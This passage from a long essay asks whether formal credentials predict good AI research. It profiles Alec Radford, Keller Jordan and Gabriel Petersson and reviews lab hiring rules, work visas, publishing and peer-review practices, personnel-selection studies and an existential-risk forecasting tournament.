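1. They trained a transformer to predict the next word in about 7,000 unpublished books. According to Neil in The New Yorker, these included romances, adventures and speculative tales. If *u*ᵢ is the word at position *i*, training raises the sum of log *P*(*u*ᵢ | *u*ᵢ₋ₖ, …, *u*ᵢ₋₁), where *P* is the probability the network gave to the word that actually came next after seeing the *k* words before it. (Strictly, the units are words or pieces of words, and *k* went up to 512.) A probability of 0.5 contributes −0.7 to the sum and a probability of 0.01 contributes −4.6, so the network improves most by correcting its worst predictions.
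2. They then adapted the whole network to one task at a time, usually with three passes through the labelled examples. They rewrote each task as plain text so that the network barely had to change. For a question with four possible answers, they attached each answer to the question in turn, and the network scored the four versions.

The network had 12 layers and about 117 million weights. GPT-3, two years later, had 175 billion. The network beat the best published result on nine of the 12 sets of questions used to test it. These are four of the 12 sets, with scores as percentages of correct answers.

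| Task | Previous best | GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right ending for a short story (Story Cloze) | 77.6 | 86.5 |
| English reading exams for Chinese pupils (RACE) | 53.3 | 59.0 |
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI) | 80.6 | 82.1 |
| The same task with only about 2,500 training examples (RTE) | 61.7 | 56.0 |

"Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training" also reports how the same network performed when it was trained on the tasks without first being trained on the books. Its average score fell by 14.8 points, which is strong evidence that learning to predict words in novels helped it with exams and logic. Keeping the books but replacing the transformer with an older design lowered the average by 5.6 points. The transformer, which Google invented, therefore accounted for part of the success. OpenAI's computers and three co-authors with doctorates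 also contributed.

OpenAI released the code and the trained network. Within four months, researchers at Google published BERT, which kept GPT's two stages, changed how the network used the surrounding words, and beat GPT. Being beaten so quickly was a good sign for GPT's approach, because it meant rivals had found the idea worth building on.

Radford was also first author of the paper on GPT-2. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced in February 2019 that this larger model could do some translation, question answering and summarisation without being trained for those tasks, so the second stage was becoming optional. OpenAI at first released only a smaller version, citing the risk of misuse, so outsiders could not check the full model until November.

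### Radford's work since leaving OpenAI

Radford left OpenAI in December 2024 to do independent research, and later became an adviser to Thinking Machines Lab, which his former colleague Mira Murati founded. His first major paper of 2026 is about AI safety.

AI companies usually let a model learn dangerous material and then train it to refuse dangerous requests. People keep finding prompts that get around the refusals. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried removing the material before training. They could not afford to train models large enough to be dangerous, so as a stand-in they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology.

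Earlier researchers had mostly removed whole documents from training data. Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. If an article about a football club includes two sentences on a knee operation, their method can drop those sentences and keep the rest. Radford's work on GPT-2 gave one reason to expect this to help, because that model had learned some French from phrases scattered through English web pages.

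They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. At the largest size, a model trained without medical tokens predicted medical text about as badly as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. Removing whole documents had the same effect as cutting the computing power to about one 30th. The model trained without medical tokens scored around chance on medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. When they retrained the models to bring the knowledge back, the filtering was ten times more robust than a leading method of erasing knowledge after training.

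The code is public, and the biggest models in the experiment needed only eight high-end chips, so a well-funded university group could repeat it. Nobody can yet infer that the method would keep a frontier model from helping to make a weapon, because frontier models are far larger and knowledge about weapons may be harder to separate from ordinary science than medicine is from biology. Encouragingly, filtering worked better as the models in the experiment grew.

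In *Introducing talkie* (April 2026), Levine, Duvenaud and Radford presented talkie, a language model trained on English text from before 1931. It lets researchers study whether a model can work out things it cannot have read. Given example programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, talkie wrote a few correct ones of its own. In the best of them, it turned a function that encodes a message into one that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus. They reported that every correct answer was a single simple line or a small change to an example, and that some later text had slipped through their filter, so the model knew a little about the Second World War.

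When talkie was released, Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing talkie* that anyone could download it, and other researchers soon tested it. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compared how well several historical models predicted text from before their own cutoff dates. Talkie did best, though it was also the largest. *Chronologic* (2026) was less favourable, despite Radford's reputation. In its tests, talkie wrote period passages better than other freely downloadable models and OpenAI's GPT-4o, but its chat version struggled with fill-in-the-gap questions, and it was only modestly good at matching the style of a given decade.

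### Jordan and the Muon optimizer

Keller Jordan's education is harder to establish than Radford's. People who cite him usually say he has no doctorate, and they may well be right, but the published accounts of his best-known work mention his employer and not his education. Yudkowsky's defenders should not present Jordan as a confirmed example.

He works on optimizers, the procedures that change a network's weights during training. After each batch of examples, the optimizer updates the weights using a gradient, which shows how the errors would change if each weight moved slightly. Adam, the standard choice for about ten years, sets the size of the change for each weight separately.

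Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Jordan and his colleagues designed Muon to treat each grid as a whole.

1. Muon keeps a fading total of recent gradients, *B*, by replacing it at each step with *μB* + *G*. Here *G* is the new gradient, and *μ*, often 0.95, sets how quickly old gradients fade.
2. Any matrix can be split into *USV*ᵀ, where *U* and *V* hold a set of directions and *S* holds the strength of each one. Muon replaces *B* with *UV*ᵀ, which keeps the directions but makes every strength equal to 1.
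3. It subtracts a small multiple of the result from the weights.

Suppose *B* has one direction of strength 10 and another of strength 0.1. Without the second step, training would move the weights 100 times as far along the strong direction as along the weak one, whereas Muon moves them equally far along both. Jordan suspected that the weak directions often matter for learning and that other optimizers move the weights too little along them.

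Splitting a large matrix exactly at every step takes too long, so Muon approximates the answer with five rounds of multiplication, which graphics chips do quickly. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) claim on their code page, *Muon optimizer*, that it gets over 30% more learning from each example and adds less than 3% to the running time.

Claims like this are common and usually don't hold up. The Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026) quotes the researcher Michael Crawshaw on the "giant graveyard of algorithms that nobody uses" left by attempts to replace Adam. Such claims often fail because the inventors tune their own method carefully but are careless in tuning Adam.

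Muon came out of a public competition, where others can check and challenge the results. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had released simple code for training a small GPT and challenged others to train it more efficiently. Jordan ran a contest to reach a fixed score on unseen text as fast as possible, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. Entrants publish their code and a log of the run, so doubters can rent the same chips and repeat the run, and supporters of Adam can tune it as well as possible and try to win. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) report in *Muon* that Muon improved the record by a factor of 1.35. The record has since fallen to a little over two minutes, from the original 45, with help from many other improvements.

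Jordan announced Muon on Twitter and described it in a blog post in December 2024. *Muon Optimizer Guide* points out that he never wrote it up as a formal paper. He chose not to because he sees no relationship between publishing impressive results about an optimizer and whether the optimizer works. He joined OpenAI around the same time. Yuchen Jin, a co-author, has publicly credited the post with getting Jordan the job. The timing fits, but Jin did not make the hiring decision.

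A method that speeds up a small model may fail on a large one. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, tested Muon at larger sizes in early 2025 and found that, after two necessary adjustments, it matched Adam's results with about half the computing power. Moonshot then used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights, and another Chinese developer used Muon for GLM-4.5. Training models of this size costs millions of dollars, and a bad choice of optimizer would waste much of that money.

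Researchers still dispute why Muon works. *Muon is Not That Special* (Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues, 2026) argues against the usual explanation, which rests on the geometry of the matrices. It presents a variant, Kaon, that has no coherent geometry but performed as well as Muon. It attributes Muon's success to getting the size of each step right. Jordan may therefore have been wrong about why his method works, but the speed records would stand.

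Jordan also had help. Muon has seven authors, and one of them, Jeremy Bernstein, who has a doctorate, had suggested the fast approximation in earlier work with Laker Newhouse. Jordan had learned enough, wherever he learned it, to see the approximation's value and test it.

### Petersson and the Sora team

Gabriel Petersson has the least schooling of the three. VietNamNet, a Vietnamese news site, reports that he left secondary school in Sweden in 2019 to join a small start-up, where he had to learn programming for the job. He then worked as a software engineer at Dataland and at Midjourney, which makes an image generator. He joined the team behind Sora, OpenAI's video generator, apparently in December 2024.

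Petersson says he taught himself machine learning with ChatGPT. According to *A high school dropout who got hired at OpenAI*, he asked it for a project, had it write the code, and fixed the bugs with its help. He then questioned it about each part until he understood the underlying ideas. He said on a podcast that he now does work normally reserved for people with doctorates, and that companies will hire anyone who can show that they write code and create value.

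This is plausible, but it is his own account. Neither article names any paper, method or code that he produced at OpenAI. Sora is the work of a team, so its quality is weak evidence about any one member. He may have done excellent work there that the company keeps private.

OpenAI had good reason to judge him carefully and could look at his code and question him at length, so its decision to hire him is real evidence that he is a capable engineer. But the job is still a substitute credential, and outsiders have to take OpenAI's judgment on trust. They cannot see what he was asked or how many similar applicants OpenAI turned away, and they don't know whether it hired him to do research or to build the software that supports it.

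### What outsiders could check

| | Who vouched for him early on | What outsiders could check | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radford | Kaggle's scoring, then investors | Contest scores, papers, code and trained models | Contest scores at once, and most later work within months |
| Jordan | Co-authors and rival entrants | Code and logs of record runs | Under an hour for a single run |
| Petersson | Three employers before OpenAI | No named research output | Not yet possible |

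OpenAI hired Radford and Jordan after both had produced work that strangers could test. Someone who distrusts the company's judgement can evaluate DCGAN or the speed records instead. Petersson's case includes no such work, so it supports only the claim that at least one leading laboratory will hire a person who did not finish school.

Radford's contests and Jordan's speed records also had a measure of success fixed in advance, which is rare even in machine learning, and entrants could not argue with the result. The GPT paper needed more interpretation, since Radford and his coauthors chose the 12 sets of questions, but other researchers had written those questions and published scores on them. The paper's importance took longer to become clear. In 2018 a reader could confirm that GPT did better on reading exams, but few foresaw ChatGPT, which appeared more than four years later.

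## Hiring rules, publishing rules and staff figures

On paper, the leading laboratories often ask for degrees but accept other evidence of ability instead. It is much harder to find out how often they do so in practice, so Google and OpenAI might still have hired Olah and Radford as rare exceptions.

### What the laboratories ask for

Anthropic makes the most welcoming statement on its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world* (as of November 2026). It tells applicants that about half of its technical staff have doctorates, about half had no previous machine learning experience, and "plenty of brilliant colleagues never went to college". It advises people who have done independent research, written a thoughtful blog post or contributed to open-source software to put that at the top of their CV.

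A physicist with a doctorate who had never trained a neural network would belong to both the half with PhDs and the half new to machine learning, because Anthropic counted a "PhD of some sort" in the July 2025 version of its page *Join the team making AI safe*. Many of the newcomers may therefore have had years of scientific training. Anthropic gives no figure for staff without a degree. Olah spent about a year at the University of Toronto, so he is not one of the colleagues who never went to college.

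In July 2025 the company gave the same two figures and mentioned "several" colleagues who had skipped college. It has grown a great deal since then but still gives both figures as "about half", so it may not have counted again.

Anthropic's job advertisements are stricter in places. In January 2026, its advertisement for *Research Engineer, Pre-training*, with a salary of at least $340,000, listed a master's degree or doctorate among the qualifications. Pre-training is the first of the two stages in the GPT paper, in which the model learns to predict text. Further down the advertisement, the company asked only for a bachelor's degree in a related field "or equivalent experience", and it encouraged people to apply even if they lacked some qualifications. An applicant with Radford's education would not meet the first requirement but could meet the second. In an April advertisement, Anthropic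 (2026) required at least a bachelor's degree or an equivalent combination of education, training and experience for full-time roles.

Google DeepMind usually asks for a doctorate or equivalent practical experience when it advertises for research scientists. OpenAI tends to ask for a research record, such as first-author papers or completed projects, and many of its advertisements name no degree. Google as a whole has long hired people without degrees. Laszlo Bock, then its head of personnel, told the New York Times in 2013 that 14% of the members of some teams had never gone to college. The Turkish news report *ChatGPT patronu 4 yıllık üniversite eğitimini uzun buluyor* (DonanımHaber, 2026) reports that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin has also said the company has hired many people without a bachelor's degree. Neither man was talking about research at DeepMind.

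These employers don't explain what counts as equivalent. A recruiter can apply the phrase generously or ignore it, and outsiders can't tell which from the advertisement.

### Doctorates among the staff

About 2% of Americans aged 25 and over have a doctorate, according to Census Bureau surveys. If half of Anthropic's technical staff have one, doctorates are about 25 times as common there as among American adults.

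The difference in people's chances is larger still. Out of 10,000 adults, about 200 have a doctorate and 9,800 do not. A company that hired 50 people from each group would take one in four of those with the degree and one in 196 of those without, a ratio of 49 to 1. (This is only a rough comparison, because some of Anthropic's staff come from other countries.)

None of this shows that Anthropic prefers people with doctorates, let alone that a doctorate makes people good at the work. Most adults never apply for such a job and could not do it. It would be fairer to compare staff with the other applicants, but Anthropic does not publish applicants' education. Suppose 1,000 people apply and the company hires 20, ten with doctorates and ten without. Half of the new staff have doctorates in every row of this table, but the applicants' chances of being hired differ from row to row.

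| Applicants with a doctorate | Applicants without | Success rate with | Success rate without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 800 | 5% | 1.25% |
| 500 | 500 | 2% | 2% |
| 800 | 200 | 1.25% | 5% |

Even the first row would not show that the degree caused anyone's success. Most people who start a doctorate in computer science are already good at mathematics and keen on research, and some would have got the job without the degree.

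Doctorates are much less common in the wider field. Kaggle, the contest site where Radford became known, surveyed its users in 2021 and received 25,973 responses. About 11% reported a doctorate, 39% a master's degree and 38% a bachelor's degree, while about 8% had no degree. Nobody checked these answers, many respondents were students, and people could count a degree they expected to finish within two years. The true share without a degree was therefore probably higher. Most of these people were not doing the kind of research Anthropic hires for, but the survey suggests that people without degrees are a small and ordinary part of the field.

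OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not appear to publish a figure like Anthropic's. No leading laboratory has said how many people without a degree apply and how many of them it hires, the figures most useful to someone considering Olah's route.

### A four-month trial

The April advertisement was for the Anthropic Fellows Program, which lets people show the company what they can do. Fellows spend four months on a research project under an Anthropic mentor. The company pays them $3,850 a week in the United States and gives them about $15,000 a month for computing. Anthropic says it considers promising people regardless of previous experience, though it also looks for fluent Python and a strong technical background.

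According to Anthropic, more than 80% of the fellows in one earlier cohort produced papers, and between 25% and 50% of fellows in previous cohorts received a full-time offer. Anthropic had already selected these fellows through references, technical tests and a discussion of research, and it does not say how many people applied or how many fellows had degrees. MATS, a programme that pairs trainees with established AI safety researchers, also takes people at very different stages, from undergraduates to people with doctorates.

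The fellowship is a fairly informative substitute credential, because a specialist watches the fellow work for months. Outsiders can also read the papers.

### Liu's 57 interviews

Alisa Liu found it hard to get hired even with doctoral training. Her *Notes on the Industry Job Search* (2026) describes 57 interviews at 11 companies and 46 calls with recruiters, towards the end of six years of doctoral study at the University of Washington. She took a job at OpenAI, and News Anyway reports that a company spokesperson confirmed the hire.

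The most common test was writing machine learning code during the interview. Liu advises applicants to practise building and debugging a transformer, with AI assistance switched off, until they can do it from memory. Some interviewers asked her to design an experiment, challenged her choices, and then gave her made-up results to interpret. Others asked rapid questions about technical terms or set mathematics problems. She concluded that companies test technical skill much more than research experience, though the experience "probably gets you the interview in the first place".

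Her doctorate had not fully prepared her for this. She studied full time, starting with the lectures from a Stanford course on building language models, which anyone can watch online. This also improved her research, and she wished she had done some of it earlier in her doctorate.

A self-taught applicant could prepare the same way, but might never get the interview. Liu says applicants sometimes need someone inside the company to vouch for them, and she advises doctoral students to make friends and collaborate widely. By her account, a doctorate helps more with reaching the tests than with passing them. But she is one applicant, and she had published several papers, so her experience does not show how recruiters treat someone with no papers and no friends in the industry.

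OpenAI tells candidates to expect four to six hours of final interviews with four to six people, focused on their area of expertise. An employer that can question applicants for that long needs a degree less as evidence of their ability, at least for the few who get that far.

### Brown's advice to students

Noam Brown, who helped develop OpenAI's o1 reasoning model, thinks promising students should leave university and join AI laboratories now. He said so in an interview released on 24 November 2026 on *Training Data*, a podcast by the investment firm Sequoia Capital. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI researcher suggests dropping out of university for AI*, he called this his most controversial opinion. He also said he had hired people who left university before their final undergraduate year, and that they had performed exceptionally well.

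Brown expects AI to keep advancing quickly over the next two years and thinks AI systems could speed up the research that produces their successors. He argues that a student who stays to graduate could miss the most important part. When the interviewer pointed out that Brown had not dropped out himself, he replied that he had studied before the current boom. He has a doctorate in computer science from Carnegie Mellon University, according to his speaker biography in OpenAI's *Thinking Machines*.

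Sam Altman is almost as sceptical about finishing a degree. DonanımHaber reports that he told a group of interns that two years at Stanford was the right length for him, though it might not be for everyone.

Brown knows how well his own recruits did, so his opinion deserves some weight. But he picked them, and his sample leaves out students who dropped out and failed to get a similar job. He also works for a company that competes for young researchers. His advice makes most sense for a student who already has an offer. Olah tells nearly everyone who writes to him to go to university, and most of them probably have no such offer, so both men could be right.

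A student who leaves before the final year has also had two or three years of university teaching, much as Radford did. Brown's recruits are therefore weak evidence about people who never enrolled.

Brown considers only the interests of the student and the laboratory. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that as AI companies draw students and professors away from universities, society may lose the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build.

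### Work visas

American immigration law is stricter about degrees than the laboratories are. The H-1B, the usual work visa for foreign engineers and researchers, covers jobs that normally require at least a bachelor's degree in a specific subject, and the worker must have that degree or its equivalent. Officials generally count three years of specialised work as one year of university. Someone who left university after one year would therefore need nine years of experience to replace a four-year degree, and someone who never went would need 12, so a gifted 20-year-old without a degree could not qualify.

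A degree from an American university also makes it easier for foreigners to work in the United States. Congress limits most companies to a shared total of 85,000 new H-1B visas a year, and reserves 20,000 of those for people with a master's degree or doctorate from an American institution. Foreign students who graduate in a technical subject can usually work in the country for up to three years without an H-1B.

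People without a degree can apply for an O-1A visa, which requires "extraordinary ability", the standard Olah had to meet. Applicants need a major international award or must satisfy at least three of eight criteria, which include scholarly articles, original contributions of major significance and a high salary. An ordinary graduate can get an H-1B if they have a suitable job offer and are selected in the lottery, but a person without a degree has to show that they are near the top of their field.

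Anthropic sponsors visas for many full-time staff but not for fellows, who must already have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada. A self-taught researcher in India usually could not take up a place, however good the application. Rules like these keep some able people without degrees out of American laboratories, so the staff figures partly reflect immigration law.

### Publishing without a university

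Anyone, with or without a degree, can submit a paper to NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, the main machine learning conferences. Reviewers don't see the authors' names. Several of them usually score each paper, the authors reply to their criticisms, and a more senior researcher recommends whether to accept it. In 2025 NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of the 21,575 papers submitted to its main track, just under a quarter.

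The anonymity often fails because authors may post the same paper online under their own names. Reviewers who know the names tend to favour famous authors. Reviewers also disagree about quality. In 2021 NeurIPS gave 882 papers to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 23% of them. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Acceptance is useful evidence that a paper is competent, but a rejected paper may be just as good.

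Most researchers post papers on arXiv without waiting for a conference. arXiv is a free online archive whose moderators check that a submission is on topic and looks like research, but do not review its claims. New submitters need an endorsement for their subject area. Until recently, an email address from a university or research institution was often enough. Since January 2026, first-time submitters have needed a personal endorsement from an established arXiv author in the area, unless they have both an institutional address and an earlier arXiv paper in that area.

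Neither version of the rule requires a degree. The new one also makes things harder for doctoral students, but they can usually ask a supervisor to endorse them, whereas a self-taught author may have to persuade a stranger.

A change in October 2025 matters more for people who write about AI risk. ArXiv's computer science section now accepts review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has reviewed and accepted them. The moderators said that AI tools had made such papers quick to produce and that hundreds were arriving every month. Most arguments about whether a future AI would kill everyone are position papers, which argue for a view and need not report a new experiment or method. A newcomer can therefore get an experiment onto arXiv more easily than an argument of this kind.

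Authors can avoid all these rules by publishing on a blog, as Jordan did with Muon. Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability research on its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread. Other specialists can still check such work, but only if they notice it. Anthropic can count on their attention, but a sound blog post by an unknown, self-taught researcher may go unchecked.

### AI-written papers

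A good paper used to be strong evidence of its author's ability, but AI systems are weakening that evidence. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers to a workshop at ICLR, with the organisers' agreement. Its AI system had proposed the ideas, run the experiments and written the text. Reviewers gave one of the papers scores high enough for acceptance, and Sakana then withdrew it as planned. The standard was fairly low, because workshops accept a much larger share of papers than the main conference does.

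By July 2026 Brown was making a stronger claim, as Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researcher Says GPT-5.6 is Better at AI Research Than Most Human Interns*. Brown works for OpenAI, which sells GPT-5.6, so his judgement needs independent support. If he is right, a model can now do much of the work that interns have traditionally used to prove themselves, and Olah entered the field as an intern.

Some invented figures show how much this could matter to an employer. Suppose that one in ten people who send a laboratory a paper is a capable researcher, and that without AI, 40% of the capable people and 2% of the others can produce a paper of a certain quality. Capable people with such papers then make up 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 of all applicants, and others with such papers make up 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018. The chance that someone who sends such a paper is capable is therefore 0.04 ÷ 0.058, or about 69%. If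 AI raises the two success rates to 60% and 30%, that chance falls to 0.06 ÷ 0.33, or about 18%. A paper of the same quality is then much weaker evidence that its sender is capable.

A sceptic can still check a paper's claims by running the code, no matter who or what wrote it. But readers lose out if they want to use a person's papers to decide whether to trust that person about something they cannot test.

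AI may be weakening peer review too. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, estimated that AI had written about a fifth of the reviews for ICLR's 2026 conference. Detection software makes mistakes, and the company profits from concern about AI-written text. But if the estimate is even roughly right, some papers are now accepted or rejected partly because of reviews written by AI.

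This doubt mostly doesn't apply to Olah and Radford, because they did their best-known work before AI systems could write a passable research paper. People starting without a degree today are in a worse position. A doctoral student has a supervisor who has watched the work develop and can say how much of it is the student's own. Someone who worked alone may have to prove the work is theirs by answering specialists' questions about the paper in person, or by writing code in front of them without AI.

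## Studies of how well credentials predict good work and good forecasts

Nobody seems to have followed AI researchers with and without degrees to find out who did better work. The nearest evidence comes from research on hiring in other occupations, scientific contests, peer review and forecasting.

### Hiring and job performance

Psychologists have tested methods of choosing employees for more than a century. They usually score people on a measure such as a test or an interview, then compare the scores with supervisors' ratings of the same people's work. A validity coefficient is the correlation between the two, so 0 means the measure is useless for predicting performance and 1 means it predicts performance perfectly.

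Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, reviewed 85 years of studies of hiring methods and found a correlation of only 0.10 between years of education and job performance. This ranked near the bottom of the 19 methods they compared, a little above handwriting analysis at 0.02. Work sample tests, in which applicants do part of the job, such as repairing a series of faulty electric motors, ranked first at 0.54.

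Schmidt and Hunter also looked at a scoring system common in government hiring. Applicants receive fixed points for each year of experience, each year of relevant schooling and each training course, regardless of how well they did. This system had a coefficient of 0.11. Scoring applicants' descriptions of their past achievements had a coefficient of 0.45, but that figure comes from five studies in an old technical report that later researchers could not find.

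The 0.10 figure for education describes people who applied for the same job, who have often had similar schooling. Applicants for a semi-skilled manual job might have between 9 and 12 years of it, and those with 12 do only slightly better on average. Schmidt and Hunter stress that education still strongly affects the level of job a person can get. They also say their conclusions apply mainly to jobs of medium complexity, such as skilled manual and clerical work. Designing neural networks is much more complex. The figure also counts years of education regardless of subject, so years spent on a doctorate in machine learning count the same as years spent studying medieval history.

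Many hiring studies can also understate how well a test predicts good work, because they include only people the employer hired. Suppose a test has a coefficient of 0.40 among all applicants, and the employer hires the half with the highest scores. The scores of those hired are only about 60% as spread out as those of all applicants, and the coefficient among them falls to about 0.25. Psychologists call this range restriction, and they usually raise the coefficient to compensate.

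Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that earlier researchers had often raised the validity coefficient too far. In most studies, researchers gave a new test to employees who had been hired by some other method. Hiring by another method usually narrows the spread of scores on the new test by less than 10%, so the coefficient needs little correction. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), they recall that a reviewer of the 2021 paper asked why they hadn't published it 40 years earlier.

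Their revised estimates also draw on newer data, including 54 studies of work samples with 10,469 people and 59 studies of job knowledge tests with 3,965. In a structured interview, interviewers ask every applicant the same questions and score the answers by fixed rules. The table's last column gives the share of people with above-average scores who turn out to be above-average workers, which would be 50% for a useless method. These percentages assume that both measures follow a bell curve.

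| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Above-average scorers who work above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of education | 0.10 | none | 53% |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% |

Sackett and colleagues could not revise the figure for education because the original source gave too little information, so comparing this old number of uncertain quality with the revised ones is not entirely fair. Other psychologists have objected that the new estimates correct too little for range restriction. But under the most generous assumptions that Sackett and colleagues considered plausible, the coefficient for structured interviews rose only to 0.48.

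The top three methods all involve something close to the job. The coding interviews that Alisa Liu described at AI companies resemble work samples, so the companies have good reason to use them. But these methods are far from reliable, and even an employer who uses them well will hire some weak people and reject some strong ones.

Range restriction also weakens Noam Brown's praise for the students he hired before they graduated as evidence about degrees. If a laboratory demands more from applicants who have no degree, the few it hires will be unusually good. A degree could then look worthless among its staff even if it helped predict good work among the applicants.

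### Outsiders in scientific contests

InnoCentive runs a website where companies post scientific problems and offer a cash prize for a solution. Usually, the company's own laboratory has already tried and failed. *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (2010), by Jeppesen and Lakhani, covers more than 12,000 scientists and 166 of these problems, which 26 firms posted between 2001 and 2005. The firms judged the entries without knowing who had sent them.

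Solvers were more likely to win the further their own field was from the problem's. Women also did better than men. Jeppesen and Lakhani regarded women as outsiders in the scientific establishment, and their explanation is that outsiders bring ways of thinking that the specialists have not tried.

This result is encouraging for outsiders, but the solvers were mostly trained scientists, and many had doctorates in another subject. It is stronger evidence that a chemist can solve a biology problem than that someone who never studied science can. The solvers also chose which problems to attempt, and an outsider who enters such a contest has probably noticed a connection to something they know well. The winners' success therefore does not mean that outsiders in general would beat specialists.

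The sponsor can also test the answers. A company that receives ten recipes for a chemical can try them all in the laboratory, and it has what it wanted even if only one works. Someone who had to pick one of the ten without testing any would probably pick a bad one. The organisers of Radford's Kaggle contests and Jordan's speed records could likewise test entries, so wrong answers did them little harm. Nobody can test predictions of human extinction this way and discard the ones that fail.

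### Famous and unknown authors

When specialists cannot test a claim quickly, the author's name may influence how they judge it. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Nobel and novice*, using a finance paper by two members of their team: Vernon Smith, who had won the Nobel prize in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. The editor of a finance journal sent 3,299 invitations to review the paper and received 534 reports.

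The main comparison used 313 reviewers who had accepted an invitation that named no author. Each then received one of three versions of the paper, which differed only in the author's name.

| Name on the paper | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 23% | 59% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name were also more likely to agree that the data supported the paper's conclusions, although the data were the same.

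A reader who knows nothing else about a paper can reasonably expect more from a Nobel laureate, but these reviewers had the paper in front of them. Philosophers and statisticians say that direct evidence screens off an indirect indicator when someone who has the direct evidence learns nothing more from the indicator. If reading the paper had screened off the author's name, the three groups would have given similar verdicts. They did not, so either the reviewers could not judge the paper fully from its contents, or they gave the name too much weight.

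The experiment used one paper in one journal. Both authors were professional academics, so it varied their fame. The two names may also suggest different national or ethnic origins, which could account for part of the gap. In another part of the experiment, some reviewers knew from the invitation that Inoua was the author. Those who agreed to review the paper anyway were more lenient, and the difference between his results and the anonymous paper's was no longer statistically significant, though Smith's advantage remained.

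There is some evidence of the same problem in computer science. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compares 71 leading conferences, some of which hide authors' names from reviewers. Newcomers had a smaller share of the papers at conferences where reviewers could see the names, after allowing for each conference's size, age and reputation. The conferences may have differed in other ways, so this is less convincing than an experiment.

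### Chance in conference decisions

Chance affects which papers are accepted even when names are hidden. In 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, and they disagreed about 23% of them. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) calculate in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that committees accepting the same share of papers at random would have disagreed about 35%. The reviewers therefore did better than random selection, though not by a wide margin.

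A paper that one committee rejected had a 15% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with about 50% for a paper the first committee accepted. The two committees' average scores correlated at 0.59, close to the 0.60 that Sackett and colleagues assume for two supervisors rating the same employee.

The committees agreed even less about honours. One chose 29 of the papers for special presentation and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists, and chance alone would have produced about one. Researchers were also unreliable judges of their own papers. Their median estimate of their chance of acceptance was about 70%, but the actual rate was around 26%, and co-authors disagreed about a third of the time over which of their joint papers was better.

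A smaller experiment at the conference in 2014 had produced similar results, with two committees disagreeing about 43 of 166 papers. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), by the organisers Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, reports that reviewers' scores for the accepted papers had no correlation with later citations. Among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, higher scores did go with more citations. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had been good at spotting poor papers but bad at spotting the best ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, but this suggests that peer review is better at filtering out bad work than at ranking good work.

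### The persuasion tournament

Forecasting tournaments are closer to the dispute about AI risk, because participants make claims about the future and researchers can later score some of those claims. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. Superforecasters earn that title by scoring exceptionally well in earlier tournaments, mostly on politics and economics, regardless of what they studied. Many are highly educated, however.

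*Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), by Ezra Karger, Josh Rosenberg and colleagues, describes a tournament in which participants made forecasts alone and then debated them in teams, with prizes for accuracy and persuasive arguments. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12% and about 2%. The two groups' forecasts converged little over months of debate.

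The tournament did not compare people with and without degrees. The experts qualified through their work on a subject. Some came from organisations that were already concerned about existential risk, so the experts as a group were probably more worried about it than AI researchers in general. Only about 30 of the experts specialised in AI.

### The Olympiad gold medal and other AI questions

In September 2025 the institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which scored the short-term predictions on 38 questions about subjects from AI to the cost of clean energy. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both groups greatly underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more.

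The clearest example was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth seven points each, and about a tenth of contestants win gold. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for gold. The Olympiad's official markers graded Google DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade its own.

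In 2022 the AI experts gave an 8.6% chance that an AI system would win gold by 2025, and the superforecasters gave 2.3%. One common way to score a forecast of an event that happened is to subtract the probability from 1 and square the result, so that 0 is perfect. The experts scored 0.84 and the superforecasters 0.95. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% would have scored 0.25.

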